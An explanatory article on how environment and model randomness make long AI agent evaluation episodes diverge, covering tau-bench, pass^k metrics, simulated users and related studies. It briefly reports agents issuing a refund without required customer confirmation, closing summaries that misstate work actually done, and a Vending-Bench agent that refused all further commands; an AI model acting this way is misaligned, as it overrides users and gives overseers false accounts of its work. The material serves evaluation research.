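# Environment Randomness and Diverging Trajectories in Long AI Agent Episodes

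## What happens in an agent episode and where chance enters

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps. It can search a database, edit a file, book a flight, or write to a customer and wait for the answer. A surrounding program passes each result back to the model, which chooses the next step based on everything so far. Developers and outside evaluators test agents by giving them tasks and counting how often they succeed or do something forbidden.

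The count usually changes when the test is repeated. One reason is that the model's output can vary even when its input does not. The other is that the agent's environment can vary. A customer may word a reply differently, a web page may have changed since yesterday, or a server may be slow. The agent then works from different information and may reach a different outcome. This matters for safety because the same agent, on the same task, may ask a customer before spending her money in one attempt and spend it without asking in the next.

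### One return request, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of customer-service tests in which a second language model plays the customer. The paper includes one task short enough to follow from start to finish. The customer, Mei Davis, has an instruction that the agent never sees. She is to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only a return or an exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also in debt and sad, and her messages are very brief. The agent's context (the text the model reads before each output) contains the shop's policy and a list of tools. Under the policy, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once.

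The episode starts with Mei's first message, which is already random because the model playing her samples its words. She may open with both requests and her postcode, or with one curt line about a bottle.

Next, the agent's model outputs either a message to Mei or a tool call. Suppose it looks up her account by name and postcode. On a second attempt, it could ask for her email address instead. Mei's instruction doesn't include one, so the conversation takes extra turns.

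The surrounding program executes the tool call and adds the result to the context. In τ-bench this step involves no chance, because the tools are ordinary Python functions that return the same order record for the same call on the same data. In a real shop, the same call could give a different result because the look-up timed out or the cheapest office chair sold out overnight.

After a few more look-ups, the agent has figures of 54.04 for returning the bottle and 41.64 for the exchange, and it tells Mei she can choose only one. Her reply is the next point where two attempts can diverge, in substance as well as wording. Simulated customers sometimes accept whatever the agent proposes. In another task, Yao and colleagues found one accepting a recommended lamp without checking its features.

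Finally, the agent calls the return tool, which updates the database, and the customer model ends the conversation. An automatic grader compares the final database with the single correct end state and searches the agent's messages for the two figures. The episode scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. Two quite different conversations can therefore both score 1, as the designers intended.

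Yao and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the success score. An agent can score 1 after issuing the return without Mei's explicit confirmation, even though the policy requires it, so an attempt that asks her first gets the same score as one that doesn't.

### Episodes, runs and the other terms

The *scaffold* is the program that surrounds the model. It passes the model its context, executes its tool calls and returns the results. The *environment* is everything outside the model and scaffold that the agent interacts with: Mei, the tools, the database, and in other tasks websites, clocks and machines.

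An *episode* is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the end state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word "trial" for the same thing. The *trajectory* is the full ordered record of an episode: messages, tool calls, tool outputs and changes of state. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the text part of it as a chain:

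C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

C₁ is the opening context, each G is something the model generated, each R is the environment's response, and ⊕ means "followed by". At every step the model reads the whole chain up to that point, so a difference in R₁ is part of the input for everything after it. (This holds exactly only for scaffolds that keep the full history. Some shorten or summarise it along the way.)

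A *run* is one pass through a whole set of tasks, with one episode per task. Readers need to distinguish runs from episodes to work out how much data is behind a published number. Bjarnason and colleagues tested coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks, using three models, two scaffolds and two sampling settings, with ten runs of each combination. That makes 120 runs and 60,000 episodes, which averaged about 31 tool calls each. But the same paper also uses "run 1" and "run 2" for two attempts at a single task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) refers to K runs per task, which here means K episodes of each task.

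"Ten runs" may mean ten episodes or, if each run covers 500 tasks, five thousand. Multiplying runs by tasks and comparing the product with the number of trajectories usually shows which is meant. Even ten full runs contain only ten episodes of each task, which is a small sample if the dangerous behaviour appears on only one task.

### What can differ in the environment

In τ-bench the only chance comes from sampling the customer's and the agent's messages. Other environments leave much more open:

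- The user: wording, the order in which details come out, decisions, changes of mind.
- Tool failures: timeouts, server errors, replies that break off halfway.
- Tool content: wrong or irrelevant data, or correct data in a new order or format.
- The state of the world: a page someone has edited, an item out of stock, files left over from an earlier episode.
- The clock: a return deadline that passes between Monday's episode and Tuesday's.
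- The machine: a command that finishes in time on an idle computer and not on a busy one.

The first three entries largely follow published taxonomies. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, sorted problems from logs of real user–agent interactions into user noise (ambiguous, contradictory or redundant instructions, drifting topics, questions that probe the agent's limits) and tool noise (failed, incomplete, erroneous, misleading or bloated responses). Their inventory is useful, but their benchmark scores are little guide to how much ordinary episodes vary. The researchers tuned their noise generator's instructions to hurt a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the task solvable, so an agent's loss shows how it copes with bad conditions.

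Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction in their metrics. They measure consistency by repeating a task under identical conditions, and they separately measure the effects of injecting tool faults, rearranging the environment without changing its meaning, and rephrasing the instructions.

Graders can also add variation. Anthropic lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of language-model graders, so two gradings of the same trajectory may disagree. This variation comes from neither the agent nor the environment, and grading a sample of trajectories twice is an easy way to estimate it.

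### Model-side randomness, and why temperature 0 does not remove it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the temperature setting controls how freely the serving software picks among them. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but identical inputs still often give different outputs because of rounding. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions affects the last digits of a sum, and that order depends on how many requests the server processes together. When two tokens are almost tied, those last digits determine which one is picked. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different versions. All of them agreed for 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New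 York City". Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the cause on a small model. Repeating inputs alone changed nothing, while processing them in batches of 32 changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, all of them near-ties. Higher numerical precision eliminated the changes. Software that fixes the order of additions also works, but it is slower, by about 34% on average according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The LMSYS software also adds a seed for each request, which makes sampling above temperature 0 repeatable. Evaluators who rent a model on someone else's server generally cannot count on either remedy.

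### Fluctuation, drift and differences in setup

Two scores for the same agent on the same tasks can differ because of *fluctuation*, the scatter of episodes around a fixed average. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent ten times through the 500 repair tasks with nothing deliberately changed, and its success rate ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Some of that scatter came from the model and some perhaps from the environment, but their experiment does not separate the two. In either case, running four times as many independent episodes of the same tasks halves the standard error of the average.

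*Drift* is a lasting change in the environment. Anthropic gives the example of research agents, where the correct answer changes as the reference material changes. If an evaluator wrote the answer key in January, an agent that reads the current page in March may give a correct answer and be marked wrong. Running a thousand episodes in March will not remove this error. An evaluator can detect drift by retesting an old, unchanged agent. If its score has changed by more than random fluctuation can explain, the environment (or the hosted model behind the agent) has changed.

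Results can also vary because of a *difference in setup*, a fixed discrepancy between two laboratories. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 to play the customers in τ-bench. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes an evaluation on the same retail tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, as the customer. The second group averaged over five runs, which reduces random fluctuation but doesn't remove the effect of using a different customer model. The two groups' scores therefore measure slightly different things, and the size of that difference could only be found by using a shared setup or testing one agent in both.

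The same physical cause can fall under more than one of these headings. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested a small reasoning model at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations. For a laboratory that always uses the same machines and batch size, this variation is a difference in setup, and repeating the test will never reveal it. On a shared server, batch size can change with the load from minute to minute, which makes it a source of fluctuation.

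### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

The usual summary of success is pass@1, the chance that a single episode succeeds, averaged over tasks. Two other measures cover repeated attempts at a task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k episodes succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent needs to succeed for every customer.

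If an agent succeeds in c of n episodes of a task, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an agent solves a task in 6 of 10 episodes and k = 2, the episodes form C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs. Both episodes succeed in 15 of these pairs, exactly one succeeds in 24, and neither succeeds in 6. pass@2 is therefore 39/45, or 87%, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. pass@1 is 60%.

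Squaring the 60% would give 36% instead of 33%. Squaring overestimates on average because the observed rate is itself uncertain. Counting pairs of distinct episodes avoids this bias.

The final figure is the average of these values over all tasks, which can differ greatly from a value calculated from the average success rate. In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and scored just under 25% on pass^8. If every task had the same 61% chance, pass^8 would be about 2%. The real figure is much higher because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. An average success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent is erratic on every task or reliable on most tasks and almost never able to solve the rest.

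### The violation rate and the single-turn score

The *violation rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent breaks a stated safety rule, such as "never issue a return without confirmation". Rabanser and colleagues report its complement, compliance, which is the fraction of tasks in which a language-model judge finds no violation. They score severity separately and keep safety out of their overall reliability average, reasoning that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine in that average.

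Success and violation are separate labels. The agent that returns Mei's bottle without asking succeeds at the task and violates the rule in the same episode. For violations, the "at least one of k" calculation gives the chance of a bad outcome rather than a good one. An agent with a 2% violation rate per episode has an 87% chance of at least one violation in 100 independent episodes.

Most older safety scores come from a simpler procedure. The evaluator collects a set of prompts, say 400 requests for dangerous help, the model answers each one once, and a grader marks every answer safe or unsafe. If 12 answers are unsafe, the score is 3%. Anthropic calls this a single-turn evaluation, which consists of a prompt, a response and grading logic. It has no tools and no user who replies. In a second run the 400 prompts are identical, so only the model's output and the grader's verdict can change.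 In a second run of Mei's agent, even the first message it reads may be different.

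## How a small early difference becomes a different trajectory

When the simulated Mei words her first message differently in a second episode, the difference stays in the context, as does any difference in what the model writes or a tool returns. Every later output depends on that context, so a difference of one token changes the probabilities of everything after it. The effect is usually tiny, and a customer who opens with "Hi" probably triggers the same look-up as one who opens with "Hello". But an episode contains thousands of tokens, and at some of them two continuations are almost equally likely. A slight shift in probability can then change which one the model produces, adding another difference to the context that may be bigger than the first.

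Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, traced this process inside a small reasoning model. They added a tiny random disturbance to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, generated text at temperature 0, and compared runs with slightly different disturbances. In about 90% of pairs, the texts were identical at first. The runs differed only in the model's internal states, and the distance between those states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs separated quickly. The distance between them did not show the smooth exponential growth of textbook chaos.

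They also limited how much earlier text the model could process. The two texts diverged when the window was large enough to keep the disturbed prompt, but not with a medium-sized window, which dropped the prompt before it had changed a single token. This is weak evidence about agents, because it comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and no tools. Still, it suggests that a scaffold that discards old messages can erase an early difference, provided the difference has left no trace in later messages or in the environment. A scaffold that keeps the full history preserves the difference. Scaffolds that summarise old messages are harder to predict, because a summary may drop the difference or restate it in new words.

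### Reads and writes

Whether two trajectories can converge again depends largely on what the agent did after they split. Some steps only read the environment. Suppose one agent looks up Mei by name and postcode, while another first asks for an email address, learns nothing useful, and then looks her up by name. A few turns later, both have the same order record and neither has changed the database. Their contexts still differ, but both can offer Mei the same choice.

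Other steps write to the environment. If the agent issues the return, the shop's once-only rule permanently prevents an exchange. Deleting a file without a backup or sending an email is also irreversible. An agent can correct some writes, such as a misspelt record, but only if it notices the mistake and has steps left to fix it.

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of an early mistake that the agent didn't notice. The benchmark has 106 office tasks in 23 real business applications, and most tasks take more than 100 steps. In one, the agent had to set up the accounts of a client company called Arcturus Digital. Claude Opus 4.6 entered both the company's name and the contact person's name in the new-customer form, and the accounting program created an individual customer, Elena Vasquez, instead of a company. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and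 a journal entry to her record. Fifty-two steps after creating the customer, it opened a balance report, found "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000, and marked the accounting work as finished. The failed check on the customer record was worth only 1 point out of 33, but four later checks failed for the same reason, which brought the loss to 10 points.

The agent did read the environment again, but the report it read would have looked right with or without the mistake. A read can only correct a trajectory if it reveals the mistake and the agent then acts on it. In another task, the same model noticed that it had dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March and opened the edit form, but it never checked whether the correction had been saved. Its closing summary gave the date as 20 March, but the bill was still dated 19 March.

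### Where 60,000 coding trajectories split

Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran the 60,000 coding episodes discussed above, also measured where trajectories first differ. They took the repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of reported problems in real software repositories, and checked each fix with automated tests. They used three models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Each model worked in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, at the model's recommended temperature and at 0.

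Within each combination of model, scaffold and temperature, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. The standard deviation is the better figure to use for another study, because the gap between best and worst tends to widen as more runs are added. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, it was 0.7 points at the recommended temperature and 1.2 at temperature 0, although ten runs are too few to tell whether it really rose.

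To locate the first difference, the researchers compared pairs of trajectories for the same task token by token, starting after the shared opening prompt. In nano-agent the median positions were:

| Model | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | token 5 (at 1.0) | token 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | token 9 (at 0.6) | token 32 |

Temperature 0 delays the split by a sentence or two. The absolute token positions are safer to quote than the percentages, because the paper equates token 5 with 0.5% of the trajectory, which implies a trajectory of about 1,000 tokens. That seems too short for an average of 31 tool calls per episode.

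In one pair of episodes, Qwen3-32B had to change the Paginator class in Django, a toolkit for building websites, so that programmers could loop directly over its pages. At temperature 0, the model produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning in both episodes. At token 94, one episode continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent then searched inside one file, whose location it had assumed. It had the right file, but it inserted the new method in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. The second agent searched a whole directory, examined more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed.

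We can't tell from this example whether token 94 decided the outcome, because many more forks followed and Qwen3-32B solved only about 16% of tasks in this scaffold anyway. To find out, we would need to restart the agent many times from each side of the fork at token 94 and compare the two success rates.

These first splits all occur in the model's opening output, before any tool has returned a result, so they are model-side forks. The environment contributes afterwards, when different commands return different results and the contexts move further apart. If some tools also behaved randomly, the study does not measure the effect of that environment-side randomness separately. In customer service, the simulated user, Mei, speaks before the agent does and may create the first difference.

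The paper also claims that variance grows as trajectories get longer. This is reasonable, but the researchers did not compare variance between short and long tasks.

The paper also describes its figure of 24.9 percentage points in two conflicting ways. The introduction and conclusion call it the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance (pass@k and pass^k), while the results section calls it the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, which occurred for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. Only the results section can be right, because DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a larger gap of 37.4 points between its pass@5 of 52.9% and its pass^5 of 15.5%.

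### The same office task three times

Shi and colleagues repeated some of their office tasks and found much larger swings within a single task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted a workflow for handling a staff grievance three times. It earned 0, 6 and 19 of the 28 available points. On an expense claim, three other models also had three attempts each, with these scores out of 1:

| Attempt | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
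|---|---|---|---|
| First episode | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second episode | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third episode | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

An evaluator who saw only the first episodes would rank Qwen far above Gemini, and one who saw only the third episodes would do the opposite. Judging only by the scores, Doubao failed the same way each time. These cases are hand-picked, but across the whole benchmark, taking the best of three attempts instead of one raised the average score of four models by about 8 points.

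Shi and colleagues restored the applications to the same initial state before every episode, and they conclude that environmental chance cannot explain the variation. That conclusion is a little too strong. A reset gives every episode the same starting data, but pages can still load at different speeds, and the same paper lists asynchronous processing and stale browser data among the agents' difficulties. Model sampling is more likely to be the main cause, but the reset doesn't show that it is the only one.

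They attribute the swings to decision points, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation. A poor choice can use up 50 steps and leave too few to recover. They say variance is highest on complex tasks spanning several applications, because more decision points mean more chances to diverge. The mechanism is plausible, but they support it only with individual cases and don't compare variance across levels of complexity.

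Such a comparison could also mislead, because scores close to zero have little room to vary. The average score fell from about 53% on the shortest tasks to under 20% on the longest. Scores could therefore vary most between episodes on tasks of medium difficulty, even if trajectories diverge more as tasks get harder.

### Very long episodes

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by the company Andon Labs, shows how much the results of very long episodes can vary. The agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original test, managed the business very well in some episodes and failed "spectacularly" in others. A collapse typically began when the agent misread its own situation, for example by assuming an order had arrived when it had not. It then went off on tangents or gave up on the business. The Decoder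 describes an episode in which a Claude agent wrongly concluded that it had to close down, tried to contact a non-existent FBI office and then refused all further commands. According to the researchers, models "rarely recover" from such loops.

The collapses weren't directly related to the context filling up, since models generally stalled well after that point. A better explanation would be that chances to go wrong accumulated and the models were unlikely to recover once they did. These models are from early 2025, and their successors may behave quite differently.

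The developers say that solving the benchmark would require low variance between episodes, but a published average can hide that variance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a newer version that lasts a simulated year and adds late deliveries and refund demands. Its headline score is the final bank balance averaged over five episodes. Five episodes that each end with $4,000 have the same average as four that end with $5,000 and one that ends with zero, though one of the five businesses in the second set has gone bankrupt.

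### A two-state model of leaving the path and returning

A simple model shows how much depends on recovery. Suppose that at each step the agent is either on a workable path or off it. An agent on the path leaves it with probability p at each step, and an agent off the path returns with probability r. If x_t is the chance of being off the path after t steps, then

x_{t+1} = (1 − r)·x_t + p·(1 − x_t)

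The agents that were already off and stayed off give the first term, and the agents that have just left give the second. Starting on the path (x₀ = 0), the solution is

x_t = p/(p + r) · [1 − (1 − p − r)^t]

With no recovery (r = 0), this reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^t. For a 2% chance of leaving per step, the results are:

| Steps | Off the path, no recovery | Off the path, 20% chance of return per step |
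|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 6% |
| 10 | 18% | 8% |
| 30 | 45% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 9% |

If an agent can't recover from errors, a long enough episode almost certainly ends off the path. If it has a 2% chance of leaving the path at each step and a 20% chance of returning, the share of episodes off the path settles near 0.02/0.22, or 9%, and long episodes are no worse than medium ones. An agent's error rate per step is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on long tasks unless the evaluator also knows how often it recovers.

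For safety, the 9% can be misleading. Recovery makes an agent more likely to end on the path, but 45% of agents still leave it at least once in 30 steps. If an agent deletes the wrong folder while off the path, returning to its task doesn't restore the folder. Time spent off the path is a better guide to that risk. Over 30 steps, it averages 7.7 steps without recovery and 2.4 with it, so recovery cuts this time by about two thirds, compared with four fifths for bad endings.

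The model also assumes that p and r stay constant, which may not be true of real agents. An agent that has repeated the same error for fifty steps has fifty examples of it in its context and may be much less likely to return than one that has just made its first mistake. Shi and colleagues found that agents passed early checkpoints more often than late ones, as would happen if recovery were poor. However, late checkpoints often depend on earlier ones and may be harder, so the decline can't be used to estimate r.

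### How a small change affects the final success rate

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) develops this kind of model further, using an absorbing Markov chain. An agent moves between working states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, until it reaches success or failure and stops. The method estimates the probabilities of these moves from recorded trajectories. It can predict how a small change, such as a less reliable tool, would alter the success rate without rerunning the benchmark.

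Let Q be the table of probabilities for moving from one working state to another in a single step. R⊕ lists the chance of finishing successfully in one step from each state. The table N = (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, then gives the expected number of steps spent in each state before the episode ends. The overall chance of success, R∞, is the visits to each state multiplied by the chance of finishing successfully from it, added up over the states. If the environment changes Q₀ to Q₀ + εΔ, the success rate changes by approximately

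R∞(ε) − R∞(0) ≈ ε · (eᵀN₀) · Δ · (N₀R⊕)

The terms have these meanings:

- Δ records which moves become more likely and which less likely, and ε is the size of the change.
- e marks the starting state, so eᵀN₀ is the expected number of visits to each state during an episode.
- N₀R⊕ is the chance of eventual success from each state.

The formula multiplies how often the agent passes the point where something changed by how much each altered move costs it.

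To apply the formula, suppose that episodes in the two-state example can end. At each step on the path, the agent has a 3% chance of finishing successfully and a 2% chance of leaving the path, and otherwise continues. At each step off the path, it has a 20% chance of returning and a 5% chance of failing for good. An average episode contains 29.4 steps on the path and 2.4 off it. The chance of eventual success is 88.2% for an agent on the path and 70.6% for one off it, so each departure lowers the chance of success by 17.6 percentage points.

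Suppose a website becomes less reliable and the chance of leaving the path rises from 2% to 3%. The formula predicts a loss of 29.4 × 0.01 × 17.6, or 5.2 points, which is close to the 4.9 points found by solving the changed model exactly. If instead the chance of returning falls from 20% to 19%, the predicted loss is only 0.4 points, because the agent spends so few steps off the path. In this example, raising the chance of leaving by one percentage point causes about twelve times as much loss as lowering the chance of returning by one percentage point.

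The paper also provides a guaranteed upper limit on the size of the change:

|R∞(ε) − R∞(0)| ≤ ε‖N₀‖²‖Δ‖‖R⊕‖ + Cε²

C = ‖N₀‖³‖Δ‖²‖R⊕‖ / (1 − ε_max‖N₀‖‖Δ‖)

For a table, the double bars mean the largest row total, ignoring minus signs, and for a list they mean the largest entry. So ‖N₀‖ is the largest expected number of steps to the end from any state, 31.8 in the example. ε_max is the largest change considered, and the limit holds only if ε_max‖N₀‖‖Δ‖ is below 1.

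For the less reliable website (ε = ε_max = 0.01, ‖Δ‖ = 2, ‖R⊕‖ = 0.03), the first term allows a change of 61 points and the second adds 105. A success rate can't change by more than 100 points, so the limit of 166 is useless here. The limit contains the square and cube of the episode's expected length, so it is weakest for the long episodes where divergence matters most. The paper recommends the limit for deciding which changes merit a new benchmark run, but the approximation is much more informative for that purpose.

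Both results rest on several assumptions. Every episode must eventually end, and all must start in the same state. The chance of success from each state must not change (a change requires an extra term). The next state must depend only on the current one, with the same probabilities early and late in the episode. This last assumption is questionable for an agent that rereads its whole history at every step. The state labels can encode some of that history, and the method includes tests that reject a model when the labels are inadequate. So far, though, the researchers have validated the method on synthetic trajectories that they generated from Markov chains. They acknowledge that this does not prove real agent trajectories behave like Markov chains.

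### When differences fade

There is good evidence that small differences don't always grow. Bjarnason and colleagues call the spread of an early difference a butterfly effect, which can give the impression that they always do.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested this with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or exploit the other. They described the same strategic character to the model in two formats and measured how much the format changed the model's cooperation rate. The model played either against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move, or against a matched copy of itself. With GPT-5.2, changing the format shifted the cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against the fixed strategies and by 75 points against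 the copy.

| Model | Effect against a copy minus effect against fixed strategies (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9 |

Interaction enlarged the effect for GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, and shrank it for DeepSeek. Part of the enlargement may come from the design. The copy is a matched player, so the new format presumably affected both sides of the game, and three of the four fixed strategies ignore what the model does. The rewording was also deliberate and stayed in the prompt for the whole game, unlike a customer's stray choice of words, so the result doesn't give a rate of growth for environment noise. But it shows that interaction can enlarge the effect for one model and shrink it for another, even with the same change and the same game, so an evaluator can't assume that an untested agent will amplify a small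 difference.

The coding results are further evidence of damping. Devstral-2's trajectories in nano-agent split within the first 1% of their length. Yet it solved 49.1% of tasks in all five episodes (pass^5) and 23.8% in none (pass@5 was 76.2%), so the outcome was the same every time for 73% of tasks. If every task had the same 63.5% chance of success (the agent's average), that would be true of only 11% of tasks. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, all five episodes had the same outcome on 63% of tasks. Much of this consistency comes from tasks that the agent finds either easy or impossible, where almost any route leads to the same result. Rabanser and colleagues likewise found that agents are more consistent in the types of action they take than in the order they take them.

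It therefore makes sense to check whether two episodes really diverged by comparing the changes the agents made to the environment before comparing their text. In Mei's case, those are the refunds they issued and the orders they changed. This comparison can still miss a difference that matters for safety, such as whether the agent asked Mei first.

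## Simulated users

In τ-bench, all the environment-side randomness comes from the *simulated user*, the language model that plays the customer. Evaluators use simulated users because people are slow and expensive. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gave its human participants 35 to 40 minutes for four shopping tasks. In *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), simulated customers cost between 0.6 and 18 cents per conversation.

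Simulated users reply differently from one episode to the next, which adds variance to the agent's score. They also behave differently from real people, which biases the score.

### Instructions, replies and the final check

Before each reply, the model playing Mei reads her private instruction and the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls. When this model outputs a stop marker, the episode ends and the grader makes its final check.

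Yao and colleagues wanted the conversation to vary but not the correct outcome. If an instruction doesn't mention a payment method, Mei may choose a credit card in one episode and a gift card in the next, and one of the two episodes will be marked as a failure even if the agent made no mistake. To avoid this, they wrote each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and revised the wording until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks that it rarely or never solved. This prevents some false failures, but it also produces simulated customers who know exactly what they want.

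*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone-support domain in which the customer can act as well as talk. The simulated customer has a mock phone with 15 tools that read its state and 15 that change it. If the agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, the customer model calls the matching tool and describes the result. The grader checks the final state, for example whether mobile data works. Some customers also have a persona that is either fairly familiar with phones or has little technical knowledge.

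The phone limits what the simulated customer can truthfully say. Barres and colleagues found user errors in 16% of telephone-support conversations and 40% of retail ones, with critical errors in 6% and 12% respectively. But in Jain and Sandhu's tests, averaged over seven simulators, the customer followed all its instructions in only 55% of telephone-support conversations, compared with 82% of retail ones. The two studies may disagree because most of Jain and Sandhu's simulators are newer, and because Jain and Sandhu count it as an error if a customer gives information before the agent asks for it. Giving the simulated user tools may therefore not be enough to prevent errors.

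### What varies between episodes

A simulated customer can vary in how she words her messages, when she gives details, and how persistent she is. She may insist on the cheaper chair in one episode and end the conversation before the agent has finished in another. She can also break her instructions. In one of Jain and Sandhu's episodes, the customer said she was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode.

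Two studies deliberately introduced difficult user behaviour to measure its effect. Wang and colleagues found that user noise typically reduced success by about 10%, less than tool noise did. Contradictory instructions did the most damage, and ambiguous ones did little. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 234 tasks in seven versions each, one with an ideal user and six with a flawed one. Missing information was by far the most harmful flaw in their test, cutting the average success rate of five leading commercial models from 42.9% to 23.5%. Contradictions cut it to 33.7%.

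The results probably disagree because the two studies handled the agent's questions differently. Wang and colleagues used a simulator that could supply the missing detail. Yang and colleagues wrote the user's turns in advance, so an agent that sensibly asked "Which date?" would not get a reply that answered it. The prewritten turns may therefore account for part of the drop from 42.9% to 23.5%.

Neither result estimates performance with an ordinary mix of users. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 1,000 real chatbot conversations, and it put 22.6% of them in one of the flawed categories. In their benchmark, six out of seven episodes have a flawed user. GPT-5.4's overall score of 37.3% would be about 42% if flawed users were as common as in the real conversations and the six flaws were equally frequent.

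### The same agent with four user models

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether the choice of user model changes the score. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran τ-bench's 115 retail tasks three times with each of four user models.

| User model | Agent's success rate | Run-to-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
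| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The highest and lowest averages are 8.9 points apart. Some gap would appear even if all four user models were equivalent, because each average comes from only three runs. Pooling the four standard deviations gives 2.7 points per run, or 1.5 points for an average of three. Four equivalent user models would then produce a gap of about 3 points on average, and a gap above 7 points only one time in twenty. So chance probably contributed to the 8.9 points but is unlikely to explain all of it. (If the researchers calculated their standard deviations by dividing by three instead of two, the one-in-twenty limit rises to 8.5 points, and the result only just passes.)

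The cause of the remaining gap is unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released more than a year after the benchmark, and the researchers acknowledge that its training data may have included the benchmark's tasks.

They also suggest that GPT-4o's low standard deviation may come from using the same model as both agent and user. Three runs are too few to support this. Even if two user models had the same true standard deviation, the larger measured one would be at least 2.75 times the smaller, the ratio of 3.3 to 1.2, in almost a quarter of three-run comparisons.

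*AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents that consult a user while working with apps, found much less variation across user models. For a coding agent that uses GPT-5.5, the standard deviations across user models were 2.2 and 1.4 points on the benchmark's two scores, compared with 4.1 for Seshadri and colleagues' four averages.

### From 67% with simulators to 45% with people

Seshadri and colleagues then replaced the simulator with about 220 participants in the United States. The same agent succeeded in 45.2% of these conversations. This rate is not directly comparable with the 67% to 76% above, because the participants worked on only 18 tasks, chosen to cover all levels of difficulty equally. On those 18 tasks, the agent's success rate with a simulated user was 50.0%, an overall difference of about 5 points. In related tests on the same tasks, the run-to-run standard deviation was 4 to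 7 points, so this difference, based on five simulated runs, could be partly chance.

The researchers' main claim is about how the difference changes with difficulty. They had run every task five times with a simulated user and sorted the tasks by the number of successes, from 0 to 5. They picked three tasks from each of the six levels and measured the average gap between people and simulator:

miscalibration = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

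Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with the simulator, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The result for US participants was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it never succeeded with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with the simulator was 60%. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators underestimate agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones.

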